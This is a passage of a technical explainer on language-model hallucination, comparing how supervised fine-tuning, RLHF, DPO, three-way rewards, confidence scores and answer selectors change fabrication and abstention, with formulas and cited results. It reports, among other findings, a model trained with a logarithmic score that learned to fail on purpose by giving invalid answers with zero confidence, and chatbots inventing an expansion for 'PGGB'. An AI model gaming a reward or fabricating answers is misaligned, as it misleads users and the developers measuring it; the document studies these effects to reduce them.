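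A later paper by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), favours a different explanation. They fine-tuned smaller open models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. It didn't fall when the unknown facts were left out of the training data.

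Kaplan and colleagues then trained a model on invented facts and varied the names in them. The damage to what the model already knew depended heavily on how the names looked, which it shouldn't if the model were learning a habit of ungrounded answering. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but a million new facts about random identifiers did almost no damage. The researchers conclude that a main cause is interference between facts that the network represents in similar ways. They reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model for drifting from the output of an earlier copy of itself, with little effect on how well it learned new facts.

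This makes Gekhman and colleagues' result weak evidence for learned guessing. However, it does not settle Schulman's claim, which was about questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 7B to study how models answer unfamiliar questions. They propose that a model learns the single blind guess that does best across all the unfamiliar training examples, then falls back on it for new unfamiliar questions. In likelihood training, the best blind guess is the overall distribution of answers in those examples.

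One test used multiple-choice exam questions. The answers to the familiar training examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached half B and half C. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on trivia questions, with different answers to the unfamiliar ones:

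- With correct answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar training question, it increasingly abstained.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers scattered at random, its abstentions had no relation to how familiar a question was.

The first of these results matches Schulman's prediction. The other two show that likelihood training can also teach a model when to abstain, if the abstentions in the training data match the gaps in the model's knowledge.

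Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when abstaining scored zero. Each choice had the higher expected score, since a random guess among four options earns $\tfrac14 \cdot 2 - \tfrac34 \cdot 3 = -1.75$ on average, which is better than −3 but worse than zero. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches a model to abstain only if abstaining scores better than guessing.

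### How a reward changes the probabilities

Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$ before this stage of training, and $r(x,y)$ the reward for that response. RLHF looks for a new distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and $\beta$ sets its size. If $\pi$ can be any distribution at all, the solution is

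$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the objective as $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second part depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. As Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, stresses, this makes RLHF a reverse-KL fit to a reweighted version of the original model, whereas pretraining is a forward-KL fit to text. If one response earns $\Delta$ more than another, training multiplies the odds between them by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$.

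DPO uses the same formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

A standard model of choice says that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels. DPO can therefore adjust the language model directly, by minimising

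$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

over pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$.

RLHF and DPO share a formula, but their responses can come from different sources, which matters for Schulman's argument. In RLHF, the model generates the responses that the reward model scores. DPO often uses a fixed collection of pairs, and if the model did not generate them, the preferred response may contain facts it has not learned. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues say their findings may also apply to DPO.

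### When a guess is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$. If the model is right with probability $c$, answering earns $c - L(1-c)$ on average. This is above zero only if

$$c > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

which is the correctness threshold. It is one half when $L = 1$, three quarters when $L = 3$, and nine tenths when $L = 9$. When wrong answers cost nothing, it is zero, and any guess is worth making. For other scores, the threshold is the gap between abstaining and being wrong, divided by the gap between being right and being wrong. The second scheme of Kang and colleagues therefore has a threshold of 3/5.

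This formula depends on how much better one response is than another, which rankings don't record. If people always rank right answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, their rankings are consistent with any threshold between 0 and 1. According to The Decoder, Schulman saw this as a weakness in OpenAI's reward model. The model predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but gave no good signal of how much better that answer was.

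Suppose a model has one candidate answer for each question in a set, and 30 per cent of those candidates are right. With $L = 1$, guessing scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, so the model should abstain. If it starts out guessing 95 per cent of the time, its odds of guessing are 19 to 1, and training multiplies them by $\exp(-0.4/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $19 \times e^{-4} \approx 0.35$, so the model still guesses about 26 per cent of the time.

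| $\beta$ | Guesses | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 95% | 28.5% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 93% | 28% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 22% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 8% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The reward is the same in every row below the first, so most of the guessing can remain under a sensible scoring rule if the penalty for change is large. Fine-tuning also removes right answers at the same rate as wrong ones, because the model can't distinguish them.

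The result depends on that last assumption. If we apply the formula to right and wrong answers separately, at $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives the right answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time, because the formula allows any distribution, including those of models that always answer correctly. A model might learn which of its candidates are right for questions that recur in training, but on new questions it has only its confidence to go by, so the average reward of −0.4 applies. When its candidates are right 80 per cent of the time, a guess earns 0.6 on average, and the same training makes the model answer almost always.

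The result also depends on how often the model abstains before fine-tuning. A model that abstains only once in a million responses would still guess more than 99 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.05$, and one that never abstains would continue never to abstain, because the exponential would be multiplying a probability of zero. In practice, either model would hardly ever produce an abstention for anyone to reward. Goldberg notes this difficulty and proposes starting with some supervised examples of "I don't know", which fits the division of labour that Schulman described.

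With DPO, the ranking does imply a threshold if the model can't tell its right guesses from its wrong ones. Suppose people compare its guess with "I don't know" on the questions above and prefer the guess only when it is right, so that the guess wins 30 per cent of the comparisons. The loss is lowest when the implied reward difference is $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ this reduces guessing to 0.4 per cent. The difference changes sign when guesses are right half the time, so the threshold is one half. A developer can raise it to $L/(1+L)$ by giving comparisons with wrong guesses $L$ times the weight of the others, with $L > 1$.

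### Whether the judgements have to be preferences

For this calculation, the training has to compare the model's answers with the truth, but it doesn't need a person to state a preference. It can use the result of the comparison in several ways.

Developers can teach a model to abstain using the usual likelihood objective. Gekhman and colleagues took a data set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know", and fine-tuned the model on the result. At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions, and 61.8 per cent of those answers were right. It therefore answered 36 per cent of all the questions correctly and 22 per cent wrongly, while the model trained on the original answers got 43 per cent right and 57 per cent wrong. Longer training made the model trained on the original answers worse but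 didn't change the accuracy of the abstaining model's answers.

So Goldberg is wrong that supervised training can't account for what a model has already learned. Developers can estimate this by querying the model, a practice that has spread since 2024. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that sample a model's responses and write "I do not know" answers for either kind of training. *PRISM* (2026) mentions two other methods: NOVA, which filters instruction data by how familiar the data are to the model, and SEAL, which lets a model reject training targets that don't match what it has learned.

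Long answers are harder to handle because they usually mix facts that the model can recall reliably with others that it can't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrite the example answers. Another model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that calls for knowledge. The base model answers every question twice, and claims that it can't recall consistently are removed. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, about 79 per cent of the claims that called for knowledge were kept.

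Becker and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on the 3,468 rewritten examples and asked it for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56 per cent of its claims, compared with 36 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It also refused 252 of the requests instead of 4. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and the percentages imply that unsupported ones fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Like the model in the worked case, it lost true statements along with false ones, but a much larger share of the false ones. Training on the base model's own answers without checking them, a method called FLAME, didn't help. The gain therefore seems to come from checking the answers and not from having the model write them.

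Such examples have two main disadvantages compared with a reward. First, they record what the base model knew before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can recall. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the current model. Second, they rely on testing facts one at a time. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models to choose between two similar scientists when one fact in a description ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 per cent across eight configurations, and models made many of these errors even though they answered the relevant questions correctly when asked them separately. A test of recall would have classed those facts as known, while a reward on the final answer would still count the choice as wrong.

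A program can supply that reward. Goldberg suggests training a separate model to compare the language model's answer with a reference answer written by a person, which uses the reference without training the language model to copy it. But a checker that is a neural network may lack the knowledge to judge an unfamiliar answer. Kang and colleagues found that reward models, too, fall back on a blind guess. If the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were all correct, it predicted high rewards for other unfamiliar answers, including false ones. They instead had the reward model's own base model write the training answers, most of which are wrong when the subject is unfamiliar, and labelled them with an automatic fact-checker. With this more cautious reward model, 64 per cent of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53 per cent with a standard one.

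A developer with a reliable checker could also leave the model alone and filter its answers. The system draws responses until the checker accepts one. If the original model is valid with probability $A$, this takes $1/A$ draws on average, and the accepted responses follow the distribution

$$p_*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{A} \ \text{ for valid } y, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

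Dymetman calls this the filtered model and shows that it is the closest error-free distribution to the original, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. Valid responses keep their relative probabilities, so filtering loses none of the original model's variety among them. But filtering can't produce a valid response that the original model would never have written. For a birthday the model doesn't know, $A$ is about 1/365 and the checker must already have the date, so looking it up would be simpler. Filtering is more useful for proofs and computer programs, where checking is often much easier than finding. For facts without a checker, the system described earlier, which returns an answer only if 45 of 50 samples agree, filters by confidence instead.

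Drawing many responses is expensive, so a developer may prefer to train the model to imitate the filter. With a reward of 1 for valid responses and 0 for the rest, the RLHF formula gives a share of valid output equal to

$$\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

If half the original output is valid, $\beta = 0.45$ raises the valid share to 90 per cent. If only a tenth is valid, reaching 90 per cent requires $\beta = 0.23$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the solution approaches the filtered model.

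That holds when the network can represent the solution. Dymetman argues that real networks often can't, and that a small $\beta$ then pushes them towards a few safe responses. In his example, a sequence of three symbols is valid if the first and last are the same, but the model predicts each symbol only from the one before it. About 35 per cent of the original model's output is valid. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ puts 97 per cent of the probability on a single valid sequence and leaves very little for the other eight. Fitting the same type of model to the filtered output by minimising forward KL keeps much more variety, but only 39 per cent of the resulting output is valid. This is the same trade-off between coverage and validity as in the two-interval example. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction and doesn't prove that it must happen in large models.

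In question answering, the easiest safe response is "I don't know". If a yes-or-no checker accepts it, abstaining scores as much as a correct answer, and the correctness threshold rises to 1. If the checker rejects it, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, and the threshold falls to 0. A threshold in between requires a third score for abstaining, so someone has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

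People may also be needed to judge answers that no checker can classify as right or wrong. Schulman noted that a long response is seldom completely wrong but may contain an error, such as one mistake in a hundred lines of code, and that some responses are misleading without being false. A person can say which of two such responses is better, but Schulman warned that the people who rank responses often lack the information to verify them.

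## What preference training did to fabrication in experiments

OpenAI first applied RLHF to a product in January 2022, when it made InstructGPT the default model for its API customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3, its base model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then applied RLHF. Raters marked whether each output made up information in tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt supplies the facts. The rate was 41 per cent for GPT-3 and 21 per cent for InstructGPT.

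This comparison can't show the effect of RLHF alone, because it also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's results for each stage, averaged over models of different sizes, separate the two effects.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

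Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the fabrication, and RLHF then brought some of it back. The paper and the post give different rates for InstructGPT (21 and 17 per cent), perhaps because OpenAI trained two RLHF variants, but both rates are more than twice that of the supervised model. Raters preferred the RLHF model's outputs even though they marked fabrication in them more often than in the supervised model's.

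The supervised model may have had an unfair advantage if it wrote shorter responses, because it would have had fewer chances to make something up. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the supervised model did well partly because its responses were very short or degenerate.

RLHF looks better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It doubled the score, while supervised fine-tuning did not improve it. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended towards true but uninformative replies, and GPT-3 was worse at declining to answer. Neither test covers the open-domain facts the theorems concern, such as an obscure person's birthday.

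### Preferences from a fact-checking program

A developer can run preference training with automatic rankings instead of human judgments. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) collected ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people, all written by the model they wanted to improve. They ranked the biographies of each person by an automatic estimate of truthfulness, then used DPO to train the model on the resulting pairs. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded 13,320 comparisons, minus ties. The other 59 people were used for testing.

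Researchers usually score biographies with a program called FactScore. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) explains that the program splits a biography into single claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and reports both the share that are correct and the total number. A reward based only on the share encourages shorter text, even if the reader learns less from it. For example, cutting a biography from 20 claims, 12 of them true, to 10 claims, 9 of them true, raises the share of correct claims from 60 to 90 per cent but leaves the reader with three fewer true facts.

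The effect of preference training on fabrication depended on where the preferred answers came from. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using DPO to make biographies more accurate. In the first, the model wrote all the biographies and FactScore ranked them. In the second, the same model wrote the preferred biographies with access to retrieved documents and the rejected ones without them. Only the first method made the model more factual than supervised fine-tuning had. The second made it hallucinate more than its supervised counterpart, even though retrieval does make biographies more accurate.

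Supervised fine-tuning showed the same effect. Training on the retrieval-based biographies produced a less factual model than training on the model's own biographies. Schulman's argument about unknown answers predicts this, since the retrieved documents contain facts the model hasn't memorized. Training a model to prefer a more accurate answer can therefore increase fabrication if the model couldn't have produced that answer from memory.

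Gains on biographies have not transferred well to other subjects. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) tested several preference-learning algorithms on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using pairs of biographies. Nearly all improved the model's FactScore on new biographies, though IPO did not. Nearly all performed poorly on three other tests, which covered open-ended requests for information, questions with false premises, and short questions about particular entities. Training on biographies apparently did little to improve the model's general ability to distinguish reliable recall from unreliable recall.

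*Factuality on Demand* uses supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. It trains a model on responses about 500 entities, each paired with a target level of factuality, so that a user can request, say, 90 per cent and accept a less informative answer. This lets the user choose the balance between accuracy and detail, which a reward would fix during training.

### A separate score for "I don't know"

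A model writing a biography can leave out doubtful claims one by one, which makes abstention hard to count. Short factual questions give a clearer test, because every response is right, wrong or an abstention. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of training on CRAG, a benchmark of such questions, starting from post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The control was a binary reward, which gave −1 to abstentions as well.

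The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Suppose a group of four contains one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.25, so the abstention, at 0, becomes more likely. With the binary reward, the average is −0.5, and the abstention becomes less likely, as do the wrong answers. Under the three-way reward, an abstention becomes more likely exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. The algorithm can therefore apply the threshold without being given information about what the model knows.

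The table shows Llama's results when it answered from memory, averaged over CRAG and three other benchmarks. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Supervised, with reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
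| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 74% |
| RL from knowledge feedback | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 58% |
| RL, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| RL, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

With the three-way reward, the model made fewer than half as many errors and gave only about one fewer right answer per hundred questions. The last column is the best guard against mistaking a model that merely answers less often for one that is more accurate. Supervised training with "I don't know" cut errors by 20 points, but the model's remaining answers were wrong as often as before, so abstaining had removed right and wrong answers in roughly equal proportion.

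That method did better with Qwen. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 73 to 54 per cent, though it answered only about a fifth of the questions. With the three-way reward, the share fell to 41 per cent and Qwen answered about a third of the questions, but right answers fell from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent of all questions, a larger drop than before.

The RLHF baseline follows the method of Ouyang and colleagues. It reduced Llama's errors from 44.5 to 35.3 per cent on CRAG, the benchmark used in training, but increased them on each of the other three benchmarks, for example from 49.2 to 60.8 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of questions from real users. This is not strong evidence, because it comes from one baseline in a paper that advocates another method, but like InstructGPT's results, it gives no sign that training on general preferences reliably reduces fabrication. RL from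 knowledge feedback, an earlier method for teaching models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge, reduced errors but led to 7 fewer right answers per hundred questions.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Reward for abstaining | Correctness threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
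| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 50 per cent removed mostly wrong answers. Raising it from 50 to 75 per cent removed about ten answers per hundred questions, six of which were right. This roughly matches the theory, because the answers withheld at this step should be those with a 50 to 75 per cent chance of being right. A developer who wants still fewer errors has to give up a growing number of correct answers. The three rows come from separate training runs, so differences of about a point may be noise.

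### What the gain depends on

The three-way reward works only if a verifier can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wei and colleagues used a language model as the verifier during training. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96 per cent of CRAG questions and got none right. Such a check can reject a correct answer because of its wording, and a model penalised often enough for correct answers will stop answering.

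It also matters whether the training uses the model's current answers. Wei and colleagues compared their method with DPO, again using Llama with retrieved documents and averaging over the four benchmarks.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| DPO with new pairs each round, third round | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
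| The same, fourth round | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| RL, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs hardly changed the error rate. Training on new pairs helped for three rounds, but then the model got worse again. Reinforcement learning, which samples new responses throughout training, produced as many right answers as the best round of DPO with far fewer errors. This fits the earlier argument that a fixed record of what a model knows becomes outdated as training changes the model.

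Another control supports the same explanation. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each question and classed the question as unknown if all of them were wrong. They then added a reward for abstaining on those questions. This reduced errors from 47.7 to 38.3 per cent in the model trained with the binary reward, but made no difference with the three-way reward, where errors stayed at about 19 per cent. Wei and colleagues suggest that the initial test couldn't account for changes in the model's knowledge during training.

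Rewarding good reasoning did not help either. In the untrained model, reasoning scores averaged 92 per cent for right answers and 12 per cent for wrong ones, so a reward for reasoning looked promising, and Wei and colleagues tried three ways of adding one. Errors on CRAG stayed between 19.1 and 19.4 per cent, and the difference between right and wrong answers shrank slightly. Rewarding only the final answer had already raised the reasoning score from 50 to 57 per cent.

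The benefits carried over to new questions. The model was trained only on CRAG, but with retrieved documents on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its errors fell from 49.0 to 14.9 per cent and its right answers rose from 44.6 to 52.3 per cent. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, errors fell from 16.3 to 12.7 per cent and right answers rose from 83.0 to 84.6 per cent. The supervised model that had learned to write "I don't know" abstained on 91 per cent of the same problems. These results are much better than those for biographies. However, all the benchmarks use questions with short, checkable answers, and transfer to long answers could still fail.

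Some of the improvement came from more correct answers rather than more abstentions. On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two options, such as which of two things is larger, errors fell from 39.8 to 16.5 per cent, while abstentions rose only from 10.7 to 14.6 per cent. Correct answers rose from about half to more than two thirds. On questions like these, the model may already have the relevant facts, in the prompt or in memory, and only need to use them properly. Training can't supply facts the model lacks, so Llama's average accuracy from memory did not rise.

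The benefit was smaller for larger models. On CRAG, training cut the error rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 24 points, but by only 9 points each for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose error rates were lower to begin with. Averaged over four benchmarks, the trained 70-billion-parameter Llama was wrong on 21.0 per cent of questions, compared with 28.3 per cent for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025. But GPT-5 was right on 65.1 per cent and the Llama on 50.9 per cent. GPT-5 therefore scores higher if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, but the Llama scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than twice as many.

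### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward both the answer and the stated confidence. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the confidence that the model states, between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability. If the model is right with probability $p$, stating $q = p$ maximizes its expected reward, which is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. The reward therefore encourages the model to state its confidence accurately and, because $p^2$ rises with $p$, to find better answers.

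Not every penalty that encourages honest confidence has this second property. The logarithmic score is the natural alternative, since it is the log loss of pretraining applied to the statement "my answer is right". With that penalty, a model that states its true confidence earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns exactly 0. A model that can't reach 65 per cent accuracy therefore does better by failing on purpose and admitting it.

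Damani and colleagues observed this on a toy prediction task. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon began giving an invalid answer with zero confidence to nearly every problem, which made its calibration almost perfect but its accuracy zero. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence was off by about 2 points on average. At that accuracy, an honest answer earns about 0.12 with the Brier score and loses about 0.30 with the logarithmic score, so both models behaved as expected from the formulas.

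Wei and colleagues point out that stated confidence doesn't itself reduce the number of false answers. It becomes useful when a reader takes it into account or a developer sets a cut-off below which the system withholds the answer.

### Selecting answers instead of training the model

A cut-off of that kind doesn't require changing the answering model. The simplest version is a prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several prompts on PopQA, a benchmark with many questions about obscure subjects. When asked simply to answer, GPT-5 mini answered 97 per cent of the questions, and 53 per cent of its answers were wrong. When told to say "I don't know" if unsure, it answered 29 per cent, and 22 per cent of those answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from answering almost every question, with 44 per cent of its answers wrong, to answering 70 per cent, with 33 per cent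 of those answers wrong.

The same instruction made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8 per cent of questions, so permission to abstain is not enough for every model. In their own prompt, Zong and colleagues ask the model to state its confidence and give it the payoffs: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With these payoffs, the model should answer only if it is at least 70 per cent confident. The prompt also lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. Averaged over the three models, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the strongest alternative that answered the same number of questions. On GPT-5 mini, though, keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better, with 32 per cent wrong against 36 per cent for the prompt when 56 per cent of the questions were answered.

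The results show that much of the ability to abstain may already be present before any special training for it. But all these models had been through post-training, so the results don't show that a base model could do the same from a prompt. When Wei and colleagues sampled several responses from Llama without the special training and took the most common one, they similarly found that more samples meant fewer errors and more abstentions.

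Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared reinforcement learning with a separate answer selector. They started from Qwen3-14B and used trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. For a requested correctness threshold $\tau$, a right answer earned $1-\tau$, a wrong one lost $\tau$ and an abstention earned 0. They trained four versions of the model by reinforcement learning, three times each. The versions differed in how many responses the algorithm compared and how the threshold entered the prompt and the reward.

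The selection systems showed or withheld the model's answers without changing them. The first prompted the original model to assess whether its own answer was true, and used the probability of "True" as the confidence score. The second adjusted this probability to match the results on 500 questions with known answers. The third, a trained selector, was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each labelled right or wrong by comparison with the reference answers. Terven and colleagues tested everything on 2,000 new questions at thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent.

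| System | Answered | Share of given answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | −0.027 to +0.009 |
| Original model's judgement of its own answers | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| The same, adjusted on 500 questions | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
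| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none given | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious and considerably improved its score. But adjusting the original model's own judgement on 500 questions did at least as well without changing the model, and the trained selector did best. The selector beat the adjusted judgement in all three training runs, with a 99 per cent interval of 0.010 to 0.026 for its advantage. The differences among the four reinforcement learning versions varied too much between runs to support any conclusion.

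The rows on selection also help show which kind of feedback produced the improvement. The model's own judgement ranked its answers fairly well (AUROC 0.78), but it was badly overconfident, so the system showed far too many answers. A few hundred checked answers corrected the overconfidence but did not change the ranking. The 8,000 checked answers improved the ranking, raising the AUROC to 0.85. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to readjust the original probability, the score did not improve, so the selector must have learned something new about the questions and answers.

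The selector learned by ordinary likelihood training on the labels "True" and "False", so it had the labelled errors that the theorems on negative examples require, without using preferences or reinforcement learning. It also took less time to train. Its three training runs took 1.9 hours on one computer, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours.

This doesn't refute *TruthRL*, because Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions for each reinforcement learning run and graded answers by exact matching. When they reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct answers that the matching had marked as errors. The sample wasn't random, so this isn't an error rate for the whole test, but it shows that training punished some correct answers. Correcting the reviewed cases hardly changed the selector's advantage.

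Their algorithm also learns nothing about the penalty for errors from a group of responses that contains no abstentions. If every response is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. In earlier experiments, Terven and colleagues did find a clear benefit from penalising errors, with all three models scoring higher with this reward than with one that treated errors and abstentions alike. But this reward gave no demonstrable advantage over the adjusted judgement of the original Qwen3-14B.

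The selector also responds better when a user asks for more caution. Raising the threshold from 65 to 85 per cent reduced the share of questions it answered from about 41 to 21 per cent. The same change reduced that share by only 2 percentage points for the reinforcement learning version trained with several thresholds, although the prompt stated the threshold and the reward in training depended on it.

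The selector did not transfer reliably from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original model did (AUROC 0.79 against 0.65), but the adjustment from TriviaQA no longer fitted. At a threshold of 65 per cent, only 54 per cent of the answers it showed were right. Its average score over the two thresholds was −0.012, which is worse than always abstaining. Correcting the reviewed grades raised the average to −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

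A selector can only withhold answers, and at high thresholds it withholds many right ones. On TriviaQA, the original model gave 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones per hundred questions, while the system with the selector gave 26 right and 4 wrong. Reinforcement learning can change the answers themselves. In Wei and colleagues' tests with retrieved documents, it reduced Llama's wrong answers from 54 to 19 per hundred questions and raised its right answers from 38 to 44.

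## When rewards favour guessing

The reward that worked best for Wei and colleagues scored an abstention above a wrong answer. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models score the two equally. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues give this as a reason why models still fabricate answers after post-training. They compare the models to students who guess at a hard exam question because a blank earns nothing. In November 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each made up an expansion, such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", instead of abstaining. The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

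### Why a blank never beats a guess

A test is binary if every response scores either 1 or 0 and every abstention scores 0. Suppose a model knows that a test is binary but doesn't know which answer is right. If one of finitely many plausible answers must be right, their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one is above zero. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero. Abstaining is therefore never the model's best choice, whatever probabilities it assigns to the answers.

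The proof shows that binary tests favour guessing over abstaining, but not by how much. For an unknown birthday, a guess gains 1/365 of a point on average, and a penalty of 1/364 of a point for each wrong date would cancel that. The proof also assumes that a right answer exists. On a question without one, a guess and an abstention both score zero on a binary test.

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks from four public leaderboards score "I don't know". Nine used binary grading, which gives no credit for abstaining: two multiple-choice exams (GPQA and MMLU-Pro), two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and Omni-MATH), two sets of reasoning tasks (BBH and MuSR), IFEval, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems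 such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an abstention may score lower than a fabrication.

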